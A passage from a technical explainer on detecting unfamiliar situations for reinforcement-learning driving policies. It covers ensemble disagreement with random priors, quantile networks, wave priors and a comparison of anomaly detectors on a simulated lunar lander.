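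Overestimated Q-values can cause a wrong choice only if the errors differ between actions. If every Q-value is 20 points too high, the best action still has the highest one. The highway network splits each Q-value into a value for the state and an advantage for the action, so an error in the state's value shifts the Q-values of all ten actions equally and does not change the decision.

Random errors of that kind probably contributed less to the highway crashes than extrapolation did. If the ten networks had made independent errors, averaging them would have cut the typical error to about a third, but the average still favoured dangerous actions in both scenes. This suggests that the ten networks shared an error, as expected if each had extrapolated the same patterns from the same traffic.

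### Equal in training, different outside it

Training may also not determine which of several policies it produces. One policy might brake correctly at every closing speed, while another brakes correctly up to 10 m/s and treats any higher speed as 10 m/s. If closing speeds in training never exceed 10 m/s, both policies earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the first, even though the second would drive into a stationary car approached at a higher speed.

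*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a DQN policy that had to classify pictures of clothing. The policy could keep guessing until it was right, and lost a point for each wrong guess. On new pictures, it either got the answer at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two other versions, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination, did as well as the original on the training pictures but better on new ones.

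They call the underlying problem *implicit partial observability*. The picture contains everything needed to identify the garment, but a policy with limited training has not fully learned how pictures relate to labels, so the answer is effectively hidden from it. Similarly, the truck's input includes the position and speed of the stationary car, but its policy lacks experience of what follows from them. The truck's input does change as the gap shrinks, so it isn't stuck with one answer as the clothing classifier was.

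Hedging can help under this kind of uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy may take actions that are not optimal in any of the environments consistent with its training. A truck, for example, might slow a little at the first sight of anything odd, to gain time. Standard training discourages this because slowing early for a distant car in simulated traffic only reduces the reward.

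More training on the same situations can make a policy perform worse in new ones. Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard policy on 50 levels of a maze game and tested it on new levels. Its test score fell during training and ended below that of an untrained, random policy. They also developed a method that trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalises disagreement between them. With 200 training levels, this method scored higher than the standard policy on new levels in three of four games and about the same in the fourth.

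Chance also affects which policy training produces. According to *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small changes in the starting weights or the order of the data can produce policies that perform very differently. The highway ensembles trained from different seeds earned nearly the same return in ordinary traffic, but this does not show that they would all treat a stationary car alike.

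### When unfamiliar vehicles do no harm

Hoel writes in his thesis that a trained policy can solve only the types of situation it was trained on. An earlier experiment seems to contradict him. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained a Double DQN policy on a simulated three-lane freeway with only passenger cars. They then tested it in traffic where a fifth of the vehicles were trucks, buses and motorcycles. The policy had no collisions in 200 one-minute runs, half of them with imperfect human drivers. Its average speed fell by less than 0.15 m/s, which they attributed mainly to chance differences between runs.

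It's hard to say how much of this success is due to the policy, because hand-written safety rules were active in every run. Without them, in comparable ordinary traffic, the same policy collided in 2% of runs with perfect drivers and 4% with imperfect ones. At those rates, 200 runs would have produced about six collisions. Makantasis and colleagues credit both the rules and the policy's input, which contained positions and speeds but no vehicle types.

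The new vehicles also drove much like the old ones. Buses had the same top speed as the slow cars, 16 m/s, and motorcycles fell between the slow and the fast cars. Only trucks were slower than the slow cars, at 14 m/s. An automated vehicle at its desired speed of 21 m/s would approach a truck at 7 m/s, compared with 5 m/s for a slow car, and would need 24.5 metres instead of 12.5 to match its speed with mild braking. The automated vehicle could sense traffic 100 metres ahead, so a policy that treated a truck as a slow car would still have had plenty of room to brake.

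The policy did less well in another test in the same study, with constant-speed traffic and the safety rules off. It had no collisions in traffic up to the density it had trained in, but two in 100 runs at twice that density. Two collisions are too few to be sure that the higher density caused them.

The policy can handle an unfamiliar vehicle safely if the action that suits the nearest familiar case also suits the new one, with some room for error. A bus at 16 m/s requires nearly the same driving as a car at 16 m/s. Braking for a stationary car takes more than six times the distance of braking for a car at 15 m/s, and mild braking is not enough.

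The policy's inputs affect which cases it treats as alike. Makantasis and colleagues divided the road into one-metre tiles and gave each tile the speed of the vehicle on it, or zero if it was empty. A bus therefore resembles a car at the same speed, except that it fills more tiles. But a stationary vehicle also has a speed of zero, so even a policy with perfect Q-values could not distinguish it from empty road. The researchers assumed that vehicles on a highway do not stop suddenly. At the policy's strongest braking, 2 m/s², stopping from 21 m/s takes 110 metres, which is more than the sensor range.

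Leaving out the vehicle type is not always safe either. At the roundabout, cars and bicycles differed in size, top speed and acceleration, and the policy's input included the type. Hiding it would have made the traffic look more familiar to the policy, but bicycles would still have behaved differently from cars. The mixed traffic was manageable, since Duan and colleagues nearly halved the number of crashes by using a different kind of model, which imitated successful drives and generated its plans step by step from random noise.

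The hand-written rules in the 2019 study cope better with extreme speeds because they compare speeds directly. One rule forbids a lane change whenever the vehicle behind in the new lane is faster, which covers a car at 55 m/s just as well as one at 26. Another sets a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead of

$$\rho_s = \frac{2\,(v_e - v_l)}{d_{\max}}$$

where $v_e$ is the automated vehicle's speed, $v_l$ the speed of the vehicle ahead and $d_{\max}$ the strongest possible braking. If the gap is shorter, the vehicle brakes at $d_{\max}$ until the speeds match. Taking the time gap as distance divided by the vehicle's own speed, the rule requires four times the stopping distance behind a stationary vehicle. It would therefore trigger braking in good time if the sensors reached far enough and reported the stopped vehicle separately from the tiles. The price is caution in ordinary traffic, where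 a slightly faster car far behind is enough to block a lane change.

A designer can also build such knowledge into the network's input. Xu and colleagues argue that networks extrapolate well when the inputs or the architecture already contain the nonlinear part of the problem, so that the network only has to learn a linear relationship. For braking, the input could be the deceleration needed to avoid a collision, $(\Delta v)^2$ divided by twice the gap. A truck at 25 m/s needs to decelerate at 1.56 m/s² to avoid a stationary car 200 metres ahead. It needs the same deceleration for a car travelling at 15 m/s only 32 metres ahead, which could easily occur in training when a car cuts in. With this input, the stationary car falls within the training range. But the designer has to know the right formula in advance, and many traffic situations have no formula as simple as the one for braking.

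## Measuring unfamiliarity by disagreement between networks

Disagreement within an ensemble is a useful warning only if the networks agree in familiar traffic and disagree in unfamiliar traffic. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the training method meant to produce this pattern. They wanted to help a policy explore during training, whereas Hoel and colleagues used the method to refuse actions after training.

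### Training the ensemble

Each member of the ensemble consists of two networks. Training adjusts the weights of the trainable network $f_k$. The computer draws the weights of the fixed network $p_k$ at random at the start and never changes them. For every state and action, the Q-value of member $k$ is a sum of the two:

$$Q_k = f_k + \beta \, p_k$$

The fixed network is called a *randomized prior function*, because it supplies part of the estimate before there is any data. The factor $\beta$ sets its size. In the highway study, $\beta$ was 50. With ten members, training goes as follows:

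1. Draw random weights for all twenty networks and give each member an empty replay buffer, a memory of its own.
2. At the start of each training run, pick one member at random. It drives for the whole run and always takes the action with its highest Q-value.
3. After every second of driving, flip a coin for each member. On heads, add the new experience to that member's buffer.
4. Draw 32 experiences from each buffer and adjust the trainable weights of the member it belongs to.

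On average, each experience goes into five of the ten buffers, and any two members share about half of their experiences. This imitates the statistical *bootstrap*, which recomputes a result on random subsamples to measure how much it depends on the particular sample.

Letting one member drive at a time is an approximate form of *Thompson sampling*, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best one. If one member overestimates the value of passing on the right, the truck will try it when that member drives, and the outcome goes into other members' buffers too. Keeping the same member in control for a whole run also lets the truck complete manoeuvres that take several decisions, such as overtaking.

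The loss is the DQN loss with the sum of the two networks in place of a single network:

$$L_k = \mathbb{E}_M\Big[\big(y_k - \beta \, p_k(s,a) - f_k(s,a)\big)^2\Big], \qquad y_k = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k^-(s',a')$$

Here $y_k$ is the member's target, and $Q_k^-$ is its Q-value calculated with an older copy of the trainable weights.

Suppose the target for some action is 82. If one member's scaled prior contributes 7, the loss is smallest when its trainable network outputs 75. A member whose prior contributes −4 needs an output of 86. Both Q-values are then 82 because each trainable network has offset its own random prior. In a state that training never visited, the trainable network has no stored experience from which to learn this correction, so some of the prior's random contribution usually remains.

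Each member also computes its targets from its own estimates, so disagreement about a state's value carries back to the states that lead to it. Osband and colleagues give the example of a state that always leads to a second state, with no reward on the way. The first state's value is then as uncertain as the second's. If all members trained towards one shared average, they would come to agree on the first state however much they disagreed on the second.

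### An example with three members

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a truck at 25 m/s is 100 metres behind another vehicle, and three ensemble members estimate the Q-value of holding speed. Their only input is the speed of the vehicle ahead, which ranged from 15 to 35 m/s in training. The correct Q-value rises in a straight line from 75 to 95 over that range. Each cell of the table is the sum of the scaled prior and the trainable network's output. Suppose also that the trainable network's output continues in a straight line below 15 m/s.

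| Speed of the vehicle ahead | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m/s | 10 + 85 = 95 | −8 + 103 = 95 | 2 + 93 = 95 |
| 15 m/s | 6 + 69 = 75 | −4 + 79 = 75 | 6 + 69 = 75 |
| 0 m/s | 13 + 57 = 70 | −11 + 61 = 50 | 9 + 51 = 60 |

The networks' outputs are similar throughout the training range. But at 0 m/s, their mean is 60 and their standard deviation is 8.2, so the coefficient of variation is 0.14, seven times the highway limit.

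The members disagree because their priors bend differently. Member A's prior falls from 10 to 6 over the training range. If it continued straight, it would reach 3 at standstill, but it bends upwards and reaches 13. Member B's prior bends the other way. Member C's prior stays straight, so its trainable network cancels it everywhere and leaves only the straight-line continuation of the data. If all three priors had been straight, all three members would have returned 60 and the coefficient of variation would have been zero.

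The mean of 60 is badly wrong in either case, because the correct value of holding speed this close to a stationary car is negative. For any correct value $Q^*$ and ensemble mean $\bar Q$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (Q_k - Q^*)^2 = \operatorname{Var}_k[Q_k] + (\bar Q - Q^*)^2$$

If the correct value is −10, the average squared error is 4,967. The variance accounts for 67 of that, and the error shared by all members accounts for the other 4,900. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses the variance among value networks to detect unfamiliar conditions and equates that variance with the squared prediction error. By the formula above, the two are equal only when the ensemble's mean is correct.

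### What the random priors contribute

Without priors, the members of an ensemble may agree where they have no data. Osband and colleagues show this in a small regression task with eleven data points, where every target is zero except the rightmost. Networks that differed only in their starting weights fitted the points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. Training on resampled data produced wide uncertainty to the right of the points, since some samples left out the rightmost one. It still produced almost none to the left, because the targets on that side were zero in every sample. Adding random priors produced uncertainty there too.

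There is an exact justification for linear models with normally distributed noise. Draw random parameters $\tilde\theta$ from the prior distribution, add noise to the targets to get $\tilde y_i$, and fit a correction $\theta$ to what remains:

$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - (f_{\tilde\theta} + f_\theta)(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\|\theta\|^2 \right]$$

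Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\lambda$ that of the prior. Osband and colleagues prove that the result is a random draw from the Bayesian posterior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data. The disagreement within an ensemble of such draws would therefore match the uncertainty in the posterior. They call this a sanity check, and it doesn't carry over to the highway policy, because that policy's networks are nonlinear and its loss doesn't penalize the size of the correction.

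The other tests measured exploration. In one, a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright. Moving the cart reduced the reward, and only balancing the pole increased it. Only the ensemble with priors ever earned a positive reward. This shows that the priors keep the ensemble's members different enough to try new things, but it doesn't show that their disagreement separates safe traffic from dangerous traffic.

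The method also requires choosing $\beta$, which Hoel and colleagues did by an informal search in both studies. If it is too small, the members barely differ in unfamiliar states, and if it is too large, the trainable networks have trouble cancelling the priors even in familiar ones. Hoel and colleagues say the right value grows with the size of the rewards, but other factors must matter too, because they used 300 at the junction, where the return was at most 10, and 50 on the highway, where it could reach 100. The junction networks were also larger.

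### Variance instead of a ratio

The coefficient of variation works when Q-values are large and positive, but at the junction they were often small, even in ordinary traffic. A crossing earned 10 points and the discount factor was 0.95, so a crossing 20 seconds away was worth 3.6 points and one 40 seconds away was worth 1.3.

If three networks estimate an action's Q-value at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their coefficient of variation is 0.41, even though the estimates differ by only a fraction of a point. Estimates of 6, 8 and 10 are spread twenty times as widely, but their coefficient is only 0.20. If the designers changed the task so that every Q-value rose by 100, the second set would become 106, 108 and 110. Its coefficient would fall to 0.015, low enough to pass the highway limit, although the networks would disagree as much as before.

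The variance, which Hoel and colleagues used at the junction, has neither problem, but it depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so a limit chosen for one reward function is meaningless for another.

### Separating chance from ignorance

An ensemble of ordinary Q-networks measures only epistemic uncertainty. Hoel and colleagues combined the ensemble with quantile networks to measure aleatoric uncertainty as well, and called the result Ensemble Quantile Networks.

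A quantile network estimates the whole spread of possible returns. It takes an extra input $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and its output $Z_\tau(s,a)$ is the return that the outcome falls below with probability $\tau$. If $Z_{0.1}$ is −3, there is a 10% chance of a return below −3. Training compares the estimate at one random level $\tau$ with a target at another random level $\tau'$:

$$\delta = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'}(s', \tilde\pi(s')) - Z_\tau(s,a)$$

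Here $\tilde\pi(s')$ is the action with the highest average return in the next state. The loss weights the error by $1-\tau$ if the target is below the estimate and by $\tau$ if it is above. At $\tau = 0.1$ the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. This pushes the estimate down until only about a tenth of the targets fall below it. This fraction is approximate because the loss squares errors of up to 10 points to make training smoother.

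In the combined method, every member is a quantile network with its own random prior:

$$Z_{k,\tau} = f_{k,\tau} + \beta \, p_{k,\tau}$$

With ten members and 32 evenly spaced levels, the computer has 320 estimates for each action, from which it calculates two variances:

$$\text{aleatoric} = \operatorname{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big] \qquad \text{epistemic} = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big]$$

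The aleatoric formula averages over the members and measures the spread between good and bad luck. The epistemic formula averages over luck and measures the spread between the members. The policy counts as confident only if each variance is below its own limit. This invented example uses three members and four levels:

| Situation | Member A | Member B | Member C | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
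| Blind junction, familiar from training | −8, 8, 8, 8 | −8, 8, 8, 8 | −8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 0 |
| Car much faster than in training | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 0 | 24 |

Hoel and colleagues give an example of each kind of uncertainty, from policies that each used only one of the two techniques. In the first, a car approached the junction slowly behind another car that had just turned off. The quantile network's estimates implied that crossing at once would usually go well, with a small chance of a collision, and the aleatoric variance was 12.0. In the second, a car approached at 23 m/s, although no car in training had exceeded 15 m/s. The ensemble's epistemic variance for crossing was 57.8, which is a standard deviation of 7.6 points in a task where success earns 10 points.

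The epistemic formula misses disagreements that leave the members' averages equal. Suppose one member estimates −8, 8, 8 and 8 while another estimates 4 at every level. Both average 4, so the epistemic variance is zero, even though they disagree about whether a crash is possible. For a vehicle, disagreement about the worst outcomes probably matters most. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) first calculates the variance between members at each level and then averages over the levels, which gives 12 in this example. With this method, the epistemic and aleatoric parts also add up to the total variance of all the estimates, which they do not with the formulas of Hoel and colleagues.

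The aleatoric estimate also depends on training. In a situation unlike any in training, the networks extrapolate both the average outcome and the spread of outcomes, so a low aleatoric variance is reassuring only when the epistemic variance is also low. The combined method took the longest to train, at 96 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 72 for the ensemble, 24 for the quantile network and 12 for the DQN policy.

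### Gaps between clusters of data

Measuring unfamiliarity this way assumes that the networks disagree more as a situation gets further from the training data. This is a common assumption. For example, *UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning policies from recorded data, treats disagreement as reliably low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, with only its scale varying between tasks.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested it and found exceptions in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. In their simplest experiment, networks learned a wavy curve from three tight clusters of 50 points each. An ensemble of ten networks without priors became confident in its wrong predictions in the gaps between the clusters. So did ten networks with random ReLU priors, the kind that Hoel and colleagues used.

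This happens for the same reason that member C was useless in the example above. Diaz-Bone and colleagues plotted random ReLU networks over the range of the data and found that the curves were nearly straight. A trainable network that cancels a nearly straight line at two clusters will also cancel most of it between them, even with no data there.

This could undermine an obvious fix for the highway policy. Suppose its designers add stationary cars to the training traffic but keep all other cars between 15 and 35 m/s. A car moving at 7 m/s then falls in the gap between the training speeds. The networks might agree about it even though none of them was trained on such a car, and the truck would then get no warning.

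Diaz-Bone and colleagues replace the ReLU prior with a sum of $m$ random waves:

$$p_k(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(\omega_{k,i} \cdot x + b_{k,i})$$

They used 1,024 waves with random frequencies $\omega$ and random offsets $b$. The frequencies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the *length scale*. The prior's values at two points a distance $d$ apart then have a correlation of about $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, which is 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Cancelling the prior at one point therefore gives almost no information about its value three length scales away. With a length scale of 5 m/s, the prior for a car at 7 m/s would have a correlation of 0.38 with its value at 0 m/s and 0.28 with its value at 15 m/s, and much of the disagreement would therefore remain between those two speeds.

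They then compared the methods on eight standard regression datasets. For each dataset, they sorted the data by one input, removed the middle third and trained on most of the rest. The detection score is the probability that a method assigns more uncertainty to a badly predicted point from the removed third than to a familiar point. Random guessing would score 0.5. They also measured how closely the uncertainty followed the size of the error.

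| Method | Mean detection score | Mean correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble without priors | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| ReLU priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Wave priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Wave priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

ReLU priors were hardly better at detection than no priors. Wave priors were clearly better on average. On the Power dataset they scored 0.907, compared with 0.608 for ReLU priors, but on the Energy dataset the ensemble without priors did best. On Kin8nm, every method scored between 0.53 and 0.61.

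The ensemble without priors was best at telling large errors from small ones. This is probably because the other methods measured uncertainty using networks that learned only to cancel their priors and never used the correct answers. Disagreement between those networks shows where data is missing but not how hard the curve is to predict there. For a driving policy, such a measure might flag harmless and dangerous oddities equally strongly.

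### How the prior disturbs value learning

In regression the targets are fixed. In Q-learning they contain the network's own estimates, which include the prior. Rearranging the ensemble's loss shows that the trainable network learns as though the reward were

$$\tilde r = r + \beta\big(\gamma \, p_k(s',a') - p_k(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 50, as on the highway, and the truck earns 1 point. If the prior network's output rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in one second, the trainable network receives an apparent reward of 5.85. If the output falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the apparent reward is −4.05. These prior values are invented, but they show how small changes in a random function can outweigh the real reward.

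A perfect learner would be unaffected, because the prior terms cancel along the route and the equation has an exact solution in which $f_k$ equals the correct Q-value minus the scaled prior. Real networks only approximate that solution, and each approximation enters the next target. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe this as the prior leaking into the reward signal as noise. In their tests it led to overestimated values, especially with priors that varied rapidly. Wave priors with a short length scale can therefore worsen this problem while solving that of the gaps.

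Their solution is to divide the work between separate networks:

$$Q_k(s,a) = b(s,a) + p_k(s,a) + c_k(s,a) + u_k(s,a)$$

The base network $b$ estimates the average return and is the same for all members. The corrector $c_k$ learns to cancel the prior, and $u_k$ estimates how much uncancelled prior lies ahead. Each has its own term in the loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma b^-(s',a') - b(s,a)\big)^2 + \big(p_k + c_k\big)^2(s,a) + \big(\gamma (p_k + c_k^- + u_k^-)(s',a') - u_k(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

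The minus signs mark slowly updated copies. Only the base network learns from the reward, and its loss term leaves out the random prior, so the prior can no longer disturb the estimate of the return. Each part also has to be accurate on its own, whereas in an ordinary loss opposite errors in different parts can cancel out.

The network $u_k$ discounts future disagreement the same way as future reward. A policy heading for poorly known states could therefore produce a warning before it reaches them. However, $u_k$ learns from stored experiences, so it could anticipate a hazard that was rare in training but not one that never occurred.

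To test the separated loss, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy for the cart and pole, and another for a simulated running robot. They then trained only the value networks, for two million steps. In six configurations of each system, they varied one speed over 20 values, some far outside what the policy normally reached. This resembles testing a driving policy on cars at increasingly unusual speeds. They labeled the policy's most-visited third of these states familiar and its least-visited third unfamiliar. To find the correct values, they ran the frozen policy 16 times from each state and averaged the returns.

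On the cart and pole task, the ordinary loss produced nearly the same uncertainty in familiar and unfamiliar states. The separated loss lowered uncertainty in familiar states and kept it high elsewhere. It improved both the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation between uncertainty and error at every length scale tested. For the running robot, it improved both only at length scales of 2.5 or more. Even with the separated loss, value estimates were poor in some rarely visited states.

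None of these regression and control tasks involves traffic. The wave prior also measures similarity by the plain distance between inputs, which suits a cart and pole better than a highway. The highway network ignores the order in which its input lists the cars, but a wave prior applied directly to that list would treat the same cars in a different order as a different input. Using the prior for driving would also require choosing a length scale. In exploration tests, Diaz-Bone and colleagues tried several values for each task and found that 1 worked best for a simple maze and 7.5 for the running robot.

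### What the amount of disagreement depends on

Even when disagreement rises in unfamiliar situations, its size may reflect how the networks were trained more than how much they have left to learn. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this for two idealised cases. If training fully determines the predictions, all the networks converge to the same answer, even when real uncertainty remains. If training does not fully determine them, as when networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, the disagreement is noise from the random starting weights, and a training parameter sets its scale. Practical ensembles lie between these cases.

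*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles but agrees about where the networks' disagreement comes from. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, uncertainty from resampling the data was only about a ninth as large as uncertainty from randomness in training. Ensemble disagreement closely followed the uncertainty from training randomness, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The paper counts this randomness as part of epistemic uncertainty because another training run could have produced a different model, and this is the main point on which the two papers differ. On either view, a limit such as 0.02 applies only to one training set-up, and changing $\beta$ or the learning rate would require a new limit.

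Networks can also keep agreeing as their errors grow. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process objects and the links between them, and found that independently trained members computed nearly the same function. When the inputs shifted away from the training data, the errors increased but the members still largely agreed. This failure isn't universal, since the highway networks, which have a different structure, did disagree about the stopped car.

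More training data of the same kind may also weaken the warning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that with unlimited familiar data, uncertainty about a model's parameters disappears, so epistemic uncertainty no longer helps detect unfamiliar inputs. Random priors are meant to counteract this, but the results for ReLU priors suggest they do so only partly. A highway policy trained for another fifty million steps in the same traffic might drive better there but give a weaker warning about a stopped car.

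## Other ways to detect an unfamiliar situation

An ensemble's Q-values can agree even in unfamiliar traffic, so detectors that don't use Q-values are useful. They model ordinary driving from recordings, score how badly new observations fit that model, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some score single observations, while others score the change between two observations or a longer stretch of driving. An engineer can add one of these detectors to a finished policy without retraining the policy.

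### Distance from ordinary states

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an observation lies from the average of the recordings, relative to how much the recordings normally vary. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a comparison of detectors, use this score:

$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^{\mathsf T} (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (x_t - \mu)$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation and $\mu$ is the average. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each input varies and which inputs vary together, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable.

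Suppose, as an invented example, that the truck's speed and the speed of the car ahead varied independently in training, each with a mean of 20 m/s and a standard deviation of 4 m/s. The detector receives the truck's speed and the car's relative speed. If the truck drives at 10 m/s and the relative speed is +10 m/s, the car is driving at its average speed of 20 m/s and the score is 6.25. If the relative speed is −10 m/s, the car is standing still and the score is 31.25. The scores differ even though each input is equally far from its average in both cases.

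The method assumes that the recordings form a single cluster. If half the recorded cars stood still and half drove at 20 m/s, a car at 10 m/s would match the average speed, even though no recorded car drove at that speed. *Kernel density estimation* avoids this problem by measuring how many recordings lie near the new observation. But it works poorly with many inputs, and the highway policy has about a hundred.

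An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If it has learned only from ordinary observations, it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared reconstruction error can serve as the score. A flexible autoencoder may also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, in which case the detector misses them.

### Errors in predicting the next state

A *transition model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. The version in OOD-RL-Bench, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), has $M$ networks that each produce $K$ possible next states. Its score is the squared error of the closest prediction:

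$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\| s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \right\|^2$$

Using the closest prediction prevents ordinary randomness from raising the score. If a car might stay in its lane or move left, each possibility should appear in some of the predictions, so at least one will be nearly right.

The highway settings suggest that such a detector might miss odd vehicles, though no driving experiment confirms this. If a truck approaches a stationary car at 25 m/s, a gap of 200 metres shrinks to 175 after one second. The new gap is the old gap minus the closing speed multiplied by the time, which is a linear rule. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate linear functions well, so a transition model might predict the approach almost perfectly and never raise an alarm.

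The model might also wrongly predict that the stationary car is about to drive off, because simulated cars on a free road accelerate to their desired speed. Each second that the car stands still would then produce a prediction error, which could help detect the unfamiliar situation.

By contrast, a detector that scores single observations may miss a car that brakes abnormally. If the car slows from 27 to 19 m/s within one second, neither speed is unusual in training, but a transition model that predicted a speed near 27 m/s would be wrong by about 8 m/s. A one-second swerve across two lanes would also produce a large error. But the model can raise an alarm only after the movement, when the next observation arrives. A car at a steady 55 m/s is more like the stationary car, because its speed is unusual but its next position is easy to predict.

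*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes the same gap in transition models, which miss unfamiliar states if each step remains predictable. The researchers tried to close it by adding a distance score for states and actions to their own transition-based detector, but this gave no discernible benefit in six simulated tasks. They tested faults in observations, actions and dynamics, so few states may have been both unfamiliar and predictable.

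### Patterns over a longer stretch

Time-series detectors summarise a window of recent observations, for instance by its average, variance and trend. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced this approach to two features per input. They started from DEXTER, a detector by Nasvytis and colleagues that computes 794. One of the two features is the mean over a window of ten steps. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_w$ is to the earlier ones:

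$$k = s \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1} (x_w - x_i)^2\right)$$

The constants $s$ and $\sigma$ set the scale. A steady input gives a value near $s$, and a sudden change gives a value near zero. For each input, DEEDEE trains an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that separate after few splits as unusual. The final score is the average over all inputs.

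In principle, a stationary car would show up as an unusual mean relative speed, and abrupt braking as a lower similarity. But averaging could hide both. If only four of a hundred inputs describe the unfamiliar car and their scores each rise by 0.5, the average rises by just 0.02. Aljaafari and colleagues warn that averaging may lose information when there are many inputs.

They tested DEEDEE on a cart balancing a pole and on two robot-arm tasks. It separated anomalous from normal steps better than PEDM in 23 of 24 tests with noise that persisted from step to step. PEDM did much better on severe changes to how one of the arms moved. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in four of five such tests, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. An abnormal swerve is probably closer to these sudden changes than to persistent noise. DEEDEE's main advantage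 is speed, since it trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and twenty for DEXTER.

A *cumulative-sum* test (CUSUM) looks for a sustained rise in an error signal $e_t$, such as the prediction error:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $\nu$ is the normal average error and $k$ is an allowance for noise. With $\nu = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and an alarm threshold of 5, a constant error of 3 adds 1.5 per step and triggers the alarm at the fourth step. A single error of 6 adds only 4.5, which is below the threshold, and the sum then shrinks. The test therefore tolerates brief glitches but needs time to accumulate evidence.

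### Eight detectors compared on a lunar lander

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues used a DQN policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary runs, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine kinds of anomaly. These runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly began a third of the way through.

The detection score in the tables is the probability that a detector scores an anomalous step higher than a clean one. The clean steps come from the same moments in a matching run, because many detectors' scores rise over time even when nothing is wrong. One detector, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart, had a detection score of 0.812 on clean runs when the later steps were labelled anomalous.

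| Detector | Mean detection score | Clean steps flagged when 95% of anomalous steps are caught | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement between next-state predictors | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
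| Divergence of neighbouring trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

Even the two best detectors would flag more than a third of clean steps if set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. The averages also hide large differences between anomalies, so the next table gives the detector with the highest detection score for each anomaly. A delay of 334 steps means that the detector raised no alarm before the run ended.

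| Anomaly | Best detector | Detection score | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in the range of readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Engine repeating one command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
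| Movements larger than normal | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually growing larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Outdated readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The detectors caught corrupted and shifted readings almost at once. Changed movement was harder to detect, especially when the change depended on the action. PEDM's detection score rose from 0.608 when movements were 15% larger than normal to 0.927 when they were 2.2 times as large as normal.

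These results fit the reasoning about vehicles, since kernel density did best when the readings shifted to unfamiliar values and PEDM did best on abnormal movement. But the lander is alone in its simulation, and every anomaly affected either the lander or its sensors. On a highway, the unfamiliar object is another vehicle, which may alter only a few of the policy's inputs.

### What a detection guarantee covers

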